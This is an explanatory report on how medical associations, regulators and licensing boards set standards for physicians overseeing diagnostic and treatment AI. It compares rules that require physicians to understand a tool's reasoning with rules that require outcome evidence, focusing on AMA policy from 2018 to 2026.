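# Physician oversight standards for diagnostic and treatment AI

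## What it means for a physician to oversee an AI system

Physician oversight of AI means a physician's duties and powers to choose an AI system for patient care, check its output, override it and answer for the result. These systems diagnose patients or recommend treatment, and most so far read medical images. By May 2024 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, had allowed 882 AI devices onto the market, the overwhelming majority in radiology, according to *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, a November 2024 report by the American Medical Association.

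Medical associations, regulators, licensing boards, hospitals and courts all influence how physicians supervise these systems, and they have not agreed on one test. Some rules are based on whether the physician can follow how the system reached its output. Others are based on evidence that patients are safe and do well when physicians use the system, so a tool can satisfy one kind of rule but not the other.

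### From scan to decision

For example, one kind of AI tool reads chest CT scans and flags possible lung nodules, small spots that are usually harmless but occasionally early cancer. After a patient's scan, the images go to the hospital's archive and then to the software, which draws a box around one spot, attaches a probability and moves the case up the radiologist's reading list. The radiologist looks at the images, writes a report and signs it. The doctor who ordered the scan then decides on the next step with the patient, such as doing nothing, repeating the scan in a few months or doing a biopsy.

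A physician can step in at four points on this path, and the first comes before the patient arrives. The hospital has to choose the tool, and someone has to decide which scanners and patients it will cover and how suspicious a spot must look before the box appears. A radiologist who takes part in these decisions can ask for local validation, meaning a test on the hospital's own patients before or during use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar tool that looks for bleeding on head CT scans. A buyer could check in advance for many of the weaknesses it lists, including images blurred by patient movement, changes left by surgery, and scanners or patient populations that differ from the developer's.

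The radiologist next reads the output, which includes the scan and the box, perhaps with a confidence score and a heatmap, a colored overlay meant to mark the regions that drove the result. Gaube and colleagues count misleading heatmaps and badly calibrated scores among the ways oversight fails. A scan with no box also needs reading, because the tool may have missed something or the images may never have reached the server. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or the evidence points elsewhere, can occur with or without a box. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a set of slides for a March 2026 briefing, separates errors of commission (following bad advice) from errors of omission (failing to act because no prompt came).

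Oversight also includes the power to override the tool. The radiologist can ignore the box, rewrite a sentence that the tool drafted, or report a nodule that it missed. But formal authority is not enough. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the capability to intervene, which takes authority, skill and willingness, from feasibility, which depends on things like time, effort and cost. A radiologist with full authority to overrule the tool and forty scans waiting is capable of intervening but has little time to do it. They warn of arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm."

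The last point of oversight comes weeks or months later, when senior radiologists and safety staff review logs of what the tool flagged and how their colleagues responded. They look for patterns that no single case reveals, such as a cluster of disagreements, a jump in the alert rate after a software update, or worse results in one group of patients. They also watch for performance drift, a change in accuracy over time as patients, equipment, practice or the software change. The remedies at this stage are broader than those available to a radiologist reading a scan. In the head-CT example, a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor.

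### Who decides, and who checks

The chest tool is clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations and leaves the decision to the clinician. Autonomous AI completes a clinical task, such as a diagnosis or a prescription renewal, without a physician approving each case. A single product can combine the two. The head-CT tool leaves the diagnosis to the radiologist, but it raises alerts and sets priorities on the reading list by itself. If it misses a patient's bleeding, the patient's place on that list could matter as much as the eventual report.

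How physicians check an AI system is a separate question from who makes the decisions. In case-by-case review, a physician checks each output before it affects the patient. In aggregate supervision, physicians monitor the system through samples, error rates and alerts instead of approving every case.

Gaube and colleagues also describe automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes, which physicians supervise in aggregate. A sensor reads the patient's glucose, and an algorithm adjusts the background flow of insulin from a pump, often while the patient sleeps. The patient still has to tell the system about meals. No physician approves a dose or sees a dosing decision in time to stop it. The patient, or sometimes a parent or a school nurse, watches the alarms and can switch the automation off. Clinicians review the accumulated record, routinely once a quarter, to see how much time the patient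 spent in the target range and how often glucose fell too low, and they change the settings accordingly.

Decision support can have both kinds of checking at once. Physicians, by definition, check autonomous AI only in aggregate, and existing rules for physicians fit it badly. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the umbrella body for the boards that license US physicians, has announced a workgroup to address this. According to *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026), the group will draft recommendations or model guidelines for the boards, with particular emphasis on tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision.

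### How often an alarm is right

Whoever checks the tool needs three measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and it depends on both the tool and how common the disease is. Radiologists use this last measure in daily work to judge how much weight to give a box the tool draws on the screen.

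Suppose 1,000 patients have a chest scan, 10 of them have cancer, and the AI tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The tool flags 9 of the 10 patients with cancer. It also flags 10% of the 990 patients without cancer, or 99 people. Only 9 of the 108 flagged patients have cancer, so the positive predictive value is about 8%. A radiologist who accepted every flag would be wrong about 11 of every 12 flagged scans. The 892 unflagged scans include the one cancer the tool missed.

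In a referral clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients have cancer, the same tool, with no change to its software, flags 90 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 without cancer, so half of its alarms are right. This difference is a large part of the argument for local validation, and a reason to distrust a single accuracy figure. In the first hospital, the tool is correct for 90% of patients, but a tool that never flagged anybody would be correct for 99%.

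The same arithmetic applies to the physician's review. Suppose the radiologist in the first hospital dismisses 90 of the 99 false alarms and, by mistake, 2 of the 9 true ones. Of the 16 alarms left, 7 are right, or about 44%, up from 8% before the review. But the radiologist has also missed two of the nine cancers the system flagged. Whether the review is an improvement depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with many needless follow-up scans and biopsies, and no one can determine that from an individual case.

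### Who sets the rules, and which ones bind

Laws and regulations mostly apply to the developer. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software from medical device regulation if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals from tests or sensors. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and practice guidelines. It must support or offer recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

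The chest tool fails the first condition. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance on how it interprets the statute, still classifies software that determines the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule as a device. Software that takes a radiologist's own written findings and drafts a summary with a recommended diagnosis can avoid enforcement if a professional reviews and finalizes the summary. If the software also analyzes the image to produce the findings, it is regulated as a device. Time pressure also matters, so a program that predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event may avoid device regulation, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours does not. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding, and the FDA tells readers to treat its "should" as a recommendation.

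Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems for human oversight. Under the amended text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system, such as physicians, must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe stop. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the date when the rules start to apply to high-risk AI inside regulated products, which would include diagnostic devices.

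In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the Federation of State Medical Boards states that licensing boards regulate the physicians who use AI tools, not the tools themselves, and holds the physician ultimately responsible. The document is nonbinding, but as JD Supra notes, the federation represents 71 boards with the authority to regulate physicians who use AI, so a physician would be unwise to treat it as mere advice. Physicians also have obligations under federal civil rights law. The AMA describes a final rule that requires physicians and hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discrimination by clinical algorithms.

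Hospitals write AI policies for their own staff, and outside bodies increasingly assess hospitals on those policies. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued AI guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025, which the National Law Review describes as not binding. A voluntary certification followed in June 2026 (DHInsights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). It covers how an organization governs AI, and the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman stresses that it does not evaluate individual products or uses. A certified hospital could therefore still use a poor nodule detector. The American College of Radiology is starting an accreditation program for radiology facilities that is closer to clinical practice, since it covers the deployment and monitoring of AI as well as its governance. The program begins with ten pilot sites in 2027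 (Jeffries, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*, 2026).

The World Medical Association and its national counterparts shape what physicians expect of each other, but only courts can compel them, and they do so after the fact. The American Medical Association expects courts to settle most questions of liability. In a malpractice case, courts apply the standard of care, the legal measure of what a reasonably competent physician would have done in the circumstances.

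### Two standards, one nodule

An understanding-focused standard is a rule that makes acceptable use depend on the physician being able to grasp and assess the basis of the AI's output. An outcome-focused standard makes it depend on evidence of accuracy, safety and patient benefit, whether or not the physician can follow the analysis. For the chest tool, the two come to roughly this:

| | Understanding-focused | Outcome-focused |
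|---|---|---|
| Physician | Examine the flagged spot, form a view of why the tool marked it, record a reason for following or dismissing the flag | Use the tool on the patients and scanners for which the evidence holds; report errors |
| Hospital | Buy tools whose output radiologists can inspect; train them and leave them time to do it | Validate locally; count missed cancers and needless biopsies; restrict or suspend the tool when results slip |
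| Developer | Disclose the design, training data and limits; show what on the scan drove the flag | Show in studies that the tool is accurate and that patients gain; supply the data for monitoring |

Suppose the tool marks a faint spot that the radiologist, even after a second look, cannot tell from many harmless ones. Suppose also that in large studies, patients whose radiologists followed the tool's flags had their cancers found earlier and lived longer. Under an outcome-focused standard, the radiologist should recommend the follow-up scan. Under an understanding-focused standard, that recommendation is a problem because "the tool flagged it" is not yet a medical reason. The FSMB comes close to this second position in saying that a physician who follows an AI recommendation without a rationale may fall short of the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may be." It does allow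 for black-box tools, whose workings are too complex for people to trace, but the physician must then give a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its output and why following it meets the standard of care. A strong track record helps justify following the output but does very little to explain how the tool reached it.

The conclusions are reversed for a tool that outlines the nodule, measures it and lists the features that made it suspicious, all of which the radiologist can check against the image. An outcome-focused standard rules out this tool, however clear its display, if the hospital has never tested it or has found that it leads to more biopsies without detecting more cancers. An understanding-focused standard gives no obvious reason to reject it, as long as the radiologist checks each flag and agrees with it.

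An outcome-focused standard measures a tool by its results over many patients, so one lucky catch or one missed cancer is not enough to show whether the tool meets it. This makes the standard hard to apply to a single disputed case, which is the kind that boards and courts see.

Rules often combine understanding of a tool with evidence of its outcomes. The FDA recommends that developers meet the Cures Act condition on independent review by giving physicians a plain-language account of the method and the data, along with the results of clinical validation studies, so part of what the physician is supposed to understand is the outcome evidence. Understanding can also range from knowing what a tool does well and badly, which is where the list in Article 14 begins, to knowing why it marked a particular spot in a particular patient. A radiologist who knows that the tool does badly on scans taken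 after surgery has the first kind of understanding. Nobody, including the developer, has the second kind when the tool is a true black box.

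## What medical associations ask of physicians

The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted its first AI policy in 2018 and has added to it several times since, most heavily in 2026. Its documents are therefore a good place to check whether guidance for physicians has moved from understanding towards outcomes. The AMA's House of Delegates, which includes representatives of state and specialty medical societies, sets policy by vote. These votes determine what the AMA lobbies for or studies, but they do not bind physicians. The AMA also publishes frameworks and guides.

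These documents contain fewer instructions to physicians than the subject suggests, because the AMA addresses much of its text to developers, insurers and lawmakers. Physicians can choose a tool, refuse it, check its output and overrule it, but they can't make it explainable or run a trial that its developer skipped. The guidance is mostly about what others must supply to make physicians' choices meaningful.

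### Evidence that a tool works

The AMA has called for evidence since its first AI policy in 2018, when its delegates committed to promoting "thoughtfully designed, high-quality, clinically validated health care AI" and to teaching physicians and patients about its promise and limits. In 2019 they added that regulators should match their scrutiny to a system's likely harms and benefits. The factors to weigh included evidence of safety, effectiveness and fairness, along with the system's methods, transparency and level of autonomy.

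A much longer set of principles followed on 12 November 2024. Delegates at that year's annual meeting had heard complaints that an earlier version's disclosure rules would burden hospitals and amount to a new form of informed consent. The final report therefore limits "disclosure" to AI that directly affects medical decisions and treatment recommendations at the point of care. Under the adopted principles, health care AI must be evidence-based, and voluntary compliance by developers is not enough.

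Most of the AMA's detail on evidence is in a list of what it thinks developers should disclose before anyone buys or uses a system. The chest tool's developer would tell the hospital which patients and settings the tool suits, where the training scans came from, how accurate their labels are, and what the tool does badly. It would also share its validation evidence, including testing by clinical experts in the intended population and against the intended clinical outcomes, results from similar hospitals, and the company's plans for catching performance drift and safety problems after the sale.

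The list sets no minimum standard for the evidence, so a developer that reports one small study with mediocre sensitivity has complied, and the hospital must decide whether the study is good enough. In its commentary on the principles, the board gives physicians part of that job. Until AI becomes part of each specialty's standard of care, they need to be diligent about using tools with validated performance in their own practice setting. This amounts to local validation, and it is one of the few AMA requests that an individual physician could fail to meet.

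A guide from the AMA's *AI Specialty Collaborative* gives clinicians without technical expertise a place to start. It has five headings: the clinical use and user, the relevance of the training and validation data, risks and their mitigation, effectiveness and performance, and workflow integration and monitoring. Transparency is a concern under all five. Still, a radiologist could assess the chest tool well under each heading and not know why it marked a particular spot.

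A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in April made the most direct request for a review of patient outcomes. It proposed regular meetings, perhaps weekly or monthly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care had involved AI recommendations, including any delayed effects of earlier treatment. At a hospital where software reads every chest scan, that would include everyone who has had a chest scan, so the reviewers would probably have to sample. They would also see only patients whose care involved AI, so they could not tell whether those patients would have done better without it. Still, the proposal would examine what happened to patients, whereas the AMA's adopted clauses rely mostly on data that developers supply.

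### What counts as explainable

*Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (Robeznieks, 2025) reports an AMA survey in which 66% of physicians used some kind of AI tool in their work in 2024, up from 38% the year before. In June 2025, the AMA's House of Delegates considered explainability, the property of giving reasons for an output that a person can interpret and act on. The council that prepared the policy admitted that "the concept of explainability is hard to explain." According to the AMA's press release, the council argued that when a clinical algorithm gives no explanation, the clinician's training and expertise are removed from the decision. The clinician can't tell where the information came from or whether it is accurate, but may feel compelled to act on it.

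Under the delegates' definition, an explainable device must give an explanation of how it arrived at its output that is "interpretable and actionable by a qualified human." A device that showed only a probability of 0.83 beside a lung nodule would not qualify, because it gives no reasons for that result. A display that outlined the nodule and listed its irregular edge and its growth since the last scan would probably qualify, because a radiologist can check both features and decide what to do about them.

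The definition concerns what a person can do with the explanation, and leaves open whether the explanation must accurately describe the computation. Suppose the chest tool responded to a marker that technicians leave on scans of sicker patients, while a separate component produced a fluent sentence about irregular edges. A radiologist could interpret that sentence and act on it. Whether the tool counts as explainable would depend on who checked it and how.

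The American Medical Association (AMA) holds that only independent third parties, such as regulators or the appropriate specialty societies, and not developers, should judge whether a medical AI tool is explainable. Its policy does not include a test for making that judgment. Delegates also directed the association to develop a list of definitions for key concepts in medical AI, which would be a first step toward one.

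The meaning of "qualified human" also varies somewhat. In the 2024 principles, it means a licensed physician with the training to provide the same service without AI. The 2025 press release refers to "physicians, and other qualified humans," a wider group. An explanation written for a radiologist would look quite different from one written for a nurse practitioner.

Developers often resist explaining their products, claiming the details are trade secrets. The AMA's delegates gave intellectual property some protection but ranked it below the need for explanation, citing patients' right to transparency and autonomy. Under AMA policy, then, explanations should let physicians both assess an output and tell patients the reasons for a recommendation. Evidence that explanations fail to help physicians catch errors would weaken the first justification but have little effect on the second.

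In the same policy, the AMA says explainability should not replace other ways of establishing safety and efficacy, such as randomized clinical trials. It expects clinical AI tools to have both an explanation and safety and efficacy data. Exceptions should be "rare and justified," and even then a tool needs safety and efficacy data before adoption or regulatory approval.

The AMA's 2025 policy is about explainability, but its requirement for data is stricter. A tool with good data and no explanation can still qualify in narrow circumstances, whereas a tool without data cannot qualify, however good its explanation.

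The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents licensing boards, allows black-box tools but makes the physician responsible for explaining them. The AMA instead wants the device to come with an independently checked explanation. This is more comfortable for physicians and arguably more sensible, since they cannot see inside the software.

In June 2026 the delegates took up explainability again, this time for clinical decision support, and what they wanted explained had changed. A year earlier they had asked for a report on how such tools could show physicians the quality of the medical evidence behind a recommendation. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) describes the resulting policy, which commits the AMA to promote transparency and explainability so that physicians have enough information to make sound decisions. Depending on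 the tool, that information may include the data sources and a grade for the medical evidence.

Although this refers to evidence throughout, it asks for understanding rather than proof of better outcomes, because a graded citation is a reason that a physician can inspect. For example, a program might recommend a blood thinner for a patient with an irregular heartbeat and cite a large, high-grade trial. From the grade, the physician can learn that the drug works in patients like those in the trial, but not whether the program picks the right patients or whether patients do better at clinics that use it. This kind of understanding differs from that in the 2025 definition, because the physician learns what medical knowledge supports the advice but might learn nothing about how the software produced it. It suits programs built on language models, since a physician can open a cited trial but has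 little hope of tracing the computation.

The policy also commits the AMA to work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for attributing, evaluating and validating evidence in these systems. That work could eventually produce real outcome requirements. The council conceded in its report to the meeting that the long-term effect of AI on patient outcomes is still undetermined.

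Other societies consider transparency to patients. According to the AMA's 2024 report, the American College of Radiology holds in its ethics statement that a transparent model must be visible and understandable to outsiders, including patients. Read literally, this standard is stricter than the AMA's, which requires only that a qualified human be able to understand the model. The American College of Physicians, the society for internal medicine, called in a 2024 position paper for honesty with patients about the use of AI. As the AMA describes that position, patients should be told that AI plays a part in treatment and decisions, but disclosing the underlying algorithm could be too burdensome, and medicine has used algorithms for years without explaining each one.

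### Keeping the physician in charge

Many of the clauses concern neither explanations nor results. They concern who has the last word.

The 2024 principles call for specified points at which a qualified human can intervene in clinical decisions influenced by AI. With few exceptions, a human in the loop should be able to override the system. The more harm a system could do, the earlier in the care plan the physician's judgment should come. For the chest tool, the software might reorder the reading list by itself, but a radiologist would weigh its finding before anyone schedules a biopsy. AI may not write records or messages on a physician's behalf without that physician's consent and final review, which is a simple form of case-by-case review. When AI has affected a patient's care, the patient should be able to ask for a further review by a licensed clinician.

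Under the AMA's definition, most family doctors would not be qualified humans for software that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, because they can't reliably grade those photographs themselves. An eye specialist would have to be the point of intervention, but the main attraction of such software is that it works where there is no eye specialist. The AMA may not have wanted this result in every setting. Its words "with few exceptions" allow some exemptions, but may not cover a whole class of useful tools.

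The principles also tell hospitals to avoid adding to clinicians' burden. Every extra point of human review adds to it, and the principles don't specify whether review or limiting the burden takes priority.

The AMA is more specific about human review when an insurer uses the AI. Its policy on claims calls for a human to examine the patient's records before any denial of care. The 2024 report cites ProPublica's reporting that tools used by Cigna denied 300,000 claims in two months, with an average of 1.2 seconds of review per claim. In June 2026 the delegates also called for audits of insurers' review tools at least once a year, and whenever the model, its training data or the relevant guidelines change materially. The 2024 clause on clinical decisions contains no similar provisions. It requires a human with the ability to override but does not specify what that human must look at first,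 so a hospital could satisfy its wording even if a radiologist spent only about a second on each flag.

The Texas Medical Association took the firmest position on autonomous AI. At its 2026 meeting, it adopted a policy against using AI as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool, or as a substitute for a physician in managing care. It then asked its delegates to take a similar resolution to the American Medical Association, according to its *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

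The policy the AMA adopted in June was milder than the Texas policy. Delegates directed the association to seek laws requiring autonomous and semiautonomous tools to work within the physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician. The tools would also have to have transparent, auditable data on safety and efficacy, fit in with continuity of care, come under suitable regulation and comply with existing AMA policy on AI. These conditions would allow autonomous tools, yet in its press release from the same meeting the AMA says that AI should be an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker."

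One way to reconcile the two is to read "at the direction of the treating physician" loosely. The physician decides that a patient is suitable, sets the limits and can stop the process, and the system works alone within those limits, much as an automated insulin pump does. That would be compatible with aggregate supervision. On a strict reading, the physician orders or approves each act, so the tool is hardly autonomous. The AMA may have to choose between these readings soon. The delegates asked for a study of how regulators might license AI that performs clinical functions, and after the meeting the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, published an op-ed about a Utah pilot of autonomous prescribing.

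The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026) addresses the profession as a whole rather than particular tools. It assigns physicians five lasting responsibilities: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in medical practice, stewarding the use of technology and advancing the profession. The stated objective "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today," and physicians are to help determine which work technology can safely support and "where human oversight remains essential."

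That last phrase implies that it isn't essential everywhere. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) nonetheless presented the AMA's position to the public in more absolute terms, reporting that humans must remain in the loop, a phrase the framework never uses. The framework also doesn't use the words "explain" or "explainability". Under the framework, technology should enter practice with appropriate evidence, and physicians should take part in continuous evaluation and intervene when a tool fails an individual patient.

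It also gives a reason to worry about skills, which is that physicians have to preserve the independent expertise that oversight requires. This connects with the 2024 definition, since a physician counts as a qualified human only while able to do the work without AI. If radiologists stop reading scans without software, fewer people will be qualified to overrule it.

### Authority for agents

AI agents can carry out several steps in a row without waiting for a person. An agent attached to the chest tool might read the scan, find the earlier one, order a follow-up and message the patient. If it misread the scan, it could order the wrong follow-up and misinform the patient before a radiologist had a chance to override it.

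The AMA released a framework for AI agents in healthcare in October 2026. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the framework's principle that agents must have evidence behind them and maintain high-quality performance to perform clinical functions. Four questions guide the association's approach, covering which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does. *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) adds that the questions are meant to guide liability and licensure.

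Asking about tasks and situations separately is useful. Evidence that an agent is good at scheduling follow-up scans for small, stable nodules supports giving it that task for those patients, but not letting it schedule biopsies or handle patients who have had lung surgery. The agent also has to maintain its performance, so it could lose a task it had been allowed. A physician's license, by contrast, covers all of medicine and seldom depends on recent performance.

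Later that month, the AMA set out its views on accountability more fully in a liability framework, which Muoio (2026) covers in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*. It also sent the FDA comments calling for risk-based oversight of generative AI. In November, the AMA published an article on licensure titled *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

### Has the guidance moved towards outcomes?

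The table sorts the clauses described above into three kinds. A dash means that none of them is of that kind.

| Document | The physician must understand | Outcomes must be shown | The physician must be in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA, 2018 and 2019 | Education on promise and limits; transparency as a factor in regulation | Clinical validation; evidence of safety, efficacy and equity | Professional oversight; level of automation as a factor in regulation |
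| AMA principles, November 2024 | Developers disclose training data, intended use and limits | Validation in the intended population and for intended outcomes; checks for drift | Qualified human able to override; final review of AI-written records |
| AMA explainability policy, June 2025 | Explanation that a qualified human can interpret and act on, with independent adjudication | Safety and efficacy data for every tool; no substitution of explanations for trials | – |
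| AMA decision support policy, June 2026 | Enough information for sound decisions, possibly with graded evidence | Standards for validation, still to come | AI assists and does not decide |
| AMA autonomous tools policy, June 2026 | Only through compliance with earlier AMA policy | Auditable safety and efficacy data | Use at the treating physician's direction |
| AMA framework on the physician's role, August 2026 | – | Appropriate evidence; continuous evaluation | Physicians help decide where oversight is essential, and they intervene |
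| AMA agentic framework, October 2026 | – | Evidence and maintained performance before clinical use | Limits on tasks and situations; someone accountable |
| Texas Medical Association, 2026 | – | – | No independent diagnosis or prescribing by AI |
| American College of Radiology, ethics statement | Model understandable to outsiders, including patients | – | – |
| American College of Physicians, 2024 | Honesty with patients about the use of AI | – | – |

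Up to 2025, the AMA asked for outcome evidence first and hardened its position on explanations later. It asked for clinical validation in 2018 and for evidence of safety and efficacy in 2019. Its early policies mention transparency and education, but the AMA did not demand until 2025 that a device explain how it reached its output, in a form that an independent body has checked.

The 2026 rows look more like a shift. In June the delegates promised to promote the importance of explainability for decision support, a weaker position than calling explainability the expected form of every clinical tool. In August the word no longer appeared, and by October the stated principle for agents was evidence and performance. Someone who read only the two frameworks could reasonably conclude that the AMA had changed its position.

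The AMA probably hasn't replaced its explainability requirement with outcome evidence, at least not yet. A framework does not repeal a vote of the House of Delegates, and the June 2026 policy on autonomous tools expressly requires compliance with AMA policy on AI, which has included the explainability clause since 2025. An agent with excellent trial results but no explanation of its reasoning would still need to qualify as one of the rare and justified exceptions. Most likely, the AMA now asks for outcome evidence in addition to explainability and emphasizes whichever suits the document. A formal amendment that let strong outcome data routinely excuse a missing explanation would show a real shift, as would a growing published list of approved exceptions.

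The outcome column is also weaker than its length suggests. "Evidence," "validation" and "performance" can all refer only to how accurately a tool finds nodules. An outcome-focused standard also requires patient benefit, since a tool can find more nodules without helping any patient live longer. The 2024 disclosure list includes intended clinical outcomes and the 2025 policy refers to randomized trials, but an accuracy study would satisfy most of the other clauses.

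Physician authority is a separate requirement from explanation and evidence. An autonomous tool could fully satisfy the first two columns, with a clear, independently verified explanation for every output and several large trials showing that patients live longer. Under the June 2026 policy, it still could operate only at the direction of a treating physician, and under the Texas policy it could not diagnose independently. Conversely, a physician could have full power to override an untested black box without understanding its outputs or having evidence that it works.

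The reasons for the demand also differ. Under the August framework, physicians weigh risks against a patient's preferences and goals and remain accountable for the decision, and a tool's accuracy can't replace either role. Another possible reason is that physicians' associations have an interest in rules that keep physicians necessary. That interest doesn't make the rules wrong, but it means that a clause reserving a task for physicians needs evidence that patients are better off when a physician does it, just as a developer's claim for a tool needs evidence.

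The AMA's earlier documents gave physicians authority however good the machine was. Under the October framework, an AI agent can earn clinical authority through evidence, so how much authority physicians keep over a given task depends partly on the agent's results. The AMA limits the tasks, requires a named party to answer for errors and rejects licensing AI as a physician. Even with these restrictions, the change is larger than any made to the explainability clauses, and the Texas policy does not allow AI to earn authority this way.

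## The case for requiring physicians to understand the AI's analysis

People who want physicians to understand an AI system's analysis mostly accept that the system also needs evidence behind it, but they argue that evidence about many patients does not settle what to do for one of them. In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) concede that doctors still use treatments whose workings nobody can explain, but argue that this does not justify omitting an explanation that developers could provide. In their view, good performance is enough by itself only when no explanation is possible, and leaving explanations out of decision support "poses a threat to core ethical values in medicine."

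*Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) defends a narrower version of this requirement. It accepts opaque software for scheduling clinics, where the worst error is a wasted text reminder. For high-risk care, it presumes that using an uninterpretable system is unethical if it foreseeably leaves clinicians unable to justify decisions to patients.

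One argument for requiring physicians to understand the AI's analysis uses an invented but realistic case. A 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department tired, unwell and slightly confused, with borderline vital signs. An AI triage system rates her at low risk of deteriorating from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so staff see patients with higher scores first. Hours later she goes into septic shock. She had been taking a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, and the model relied heavily on a fast heartbeat as a sign of sepsis. Investigators never learn why the system gave so little weight to her confusion, because the vendor treats the model's design as a trade secret.

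### Four meanings of "understanding"

A physician could understand this triage system in four ways. They could know its intended use and inputs, for example that it is meant for adults in emergency departments and uses heart rate, temperature and blood pressure. They could know its tested performance, meaning how many sepsis cases it caught and missed, and in which patients. They could know the reasons for this output, for example that the woman's normal heart rate lowered her score. Or they could know the internal mechanism, the calculation that turns a patient's record into a score using perhaps millions of numerical weights.

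Amann and colleagues distinguish two levels of understanding. At the first level, a physician knows which inputs matter to the system in general. At the second, the physician knows which inputs mattered for an individual prediction. They compare the first level to a laboratory test, where doctors know the chemistry but can't explain any individual result. They think a general ranking of inputs might be enough for low-risk uses, but other uses will need reasons for each output.

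Ibrahim and Hudson, who defend the requirement, want an explanation to identify the main clinical features behind the output, give the reasoning in medical terms and state the known error rates for patients with that presentation. They expressly do not ask for the mathematics. Physicians interviewed for *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* were reluctant to trust a system whose conclusions they could not follow, but they did not necessarily want to understand every parameter.

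### Catching a bad input

An AI system can go wrong because somebody entered a false value, because a value is missing, or because a correct value doesn't mean what it usually means. The woman's heart rate is an example of the last. Suppose a simpler triage program gives 3 points for a fast heartbeat, 1 for confusion and 1 for rapid breathing, and raises an alert at 4. Because the beta-blocker keeps her heart rate down, the woman scores 2 instead of 5. A doctor who sees only "low risk" has nothing to question, but one who sees the points can notice the zero beside heart rate, remember the drug and call a senior colleague.

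A doctor who knew only that the program relied on heart rate could have reached the same conclusion, but would have had to think of it unprompted, in a crowded department, about a patient the software had just marked as safe. A list of inputs is often enough to catch false or missing values, since a doctor who knows that the program uses body weight can check whether the recorded weight is right. Reasons for the output become more useful as the number of inputs grows, because the doctor can use them to decide which of fifty values to check.

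Explanations are also useful when the doctor and the system disagree. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) calls this the reconciliation problem. A doctor who suspects sepsis and sees a low risk score can't tell whether the score reflects reassuring data or a missed warning sign. Physicians interviewed for *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* wanted to see the system's reasoning, particularly when its conclusion differed from their own assessment.

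Amann and colleagues acknowledge that this argument has limits. They expect explanations to help mostly with systematic errors, which recur in the same kind of patient. Random errors are harder to spot and will probably go unnoticed when the tool and the physician agree.

Amann and colleagues' clearest example of a systematic error is a model developed at Mount Sinai Hospital that seemed very good at identifying high-risk patients from X-rays but did badly everywhere else. It had learned to recognize the X-ray machine the hospital used for intensive care patients. Showing what drove its predictions could have exposed this, but Amann and colleagues expect developers to run such checks before a product reaches clinical testing. The example supports having someone examine the reasons for a model's outputs, though that person need not be the physician at the bedside.

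### Patients unlike those in the tests

A system can also fail because the patient differs from the people in its training data. Amann and colleagues note that developers can reduce this bias but rarely eliminate it, so some patients will get worse predictions than the published accuracy suggests. A physician who recognizes such a patient can give the output less weight.

For this argument, physicians need to know how the AI performed in testing, but it is less clear that they need to know anything more. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers published over six years on whether clinical AI has to be explainable, and found neither a consensus nor a trend. One author it quotes argues that a doctor can decide against prescribing lithium if the patient's age or ethnicity was very poorly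 represented in the drug's trials, and that a black box allows no such judgment. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a clinician can compare a patient with a black box's training data in the same way, provided the developer discloses those data.

The reply is convincing for any characteristic that the developer recorded. Age and sex will usually be in the documentation, but the developer of a sepsis model may never have counted patients on beta-blockers separately. The doctor treating the woman in the emergency department would then find no warning in any table of results, but might find one in a display of the reasons for her score. Good performance data, broken down by patient group, therefore provide most of the protection, and explanations are a backup for the differences that nobody thought to test.

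### Informing the patient

Amann and colleagues argue that a patient can't properly consent to care based on an AI recommendation unless the physician can explain the process behind it. Their minimum requirement is fairly modest. They compare it with consent to an MRI scan, for which a patient needs to understand the core principles and the risks but not every detail. The physician should at least be able to describe the AI system's inputs and outputs, and how it learned from examples. A physician who knows the system's intended use, inputs and tested performance can do nearly all of this without knowing why it produced a particular output.

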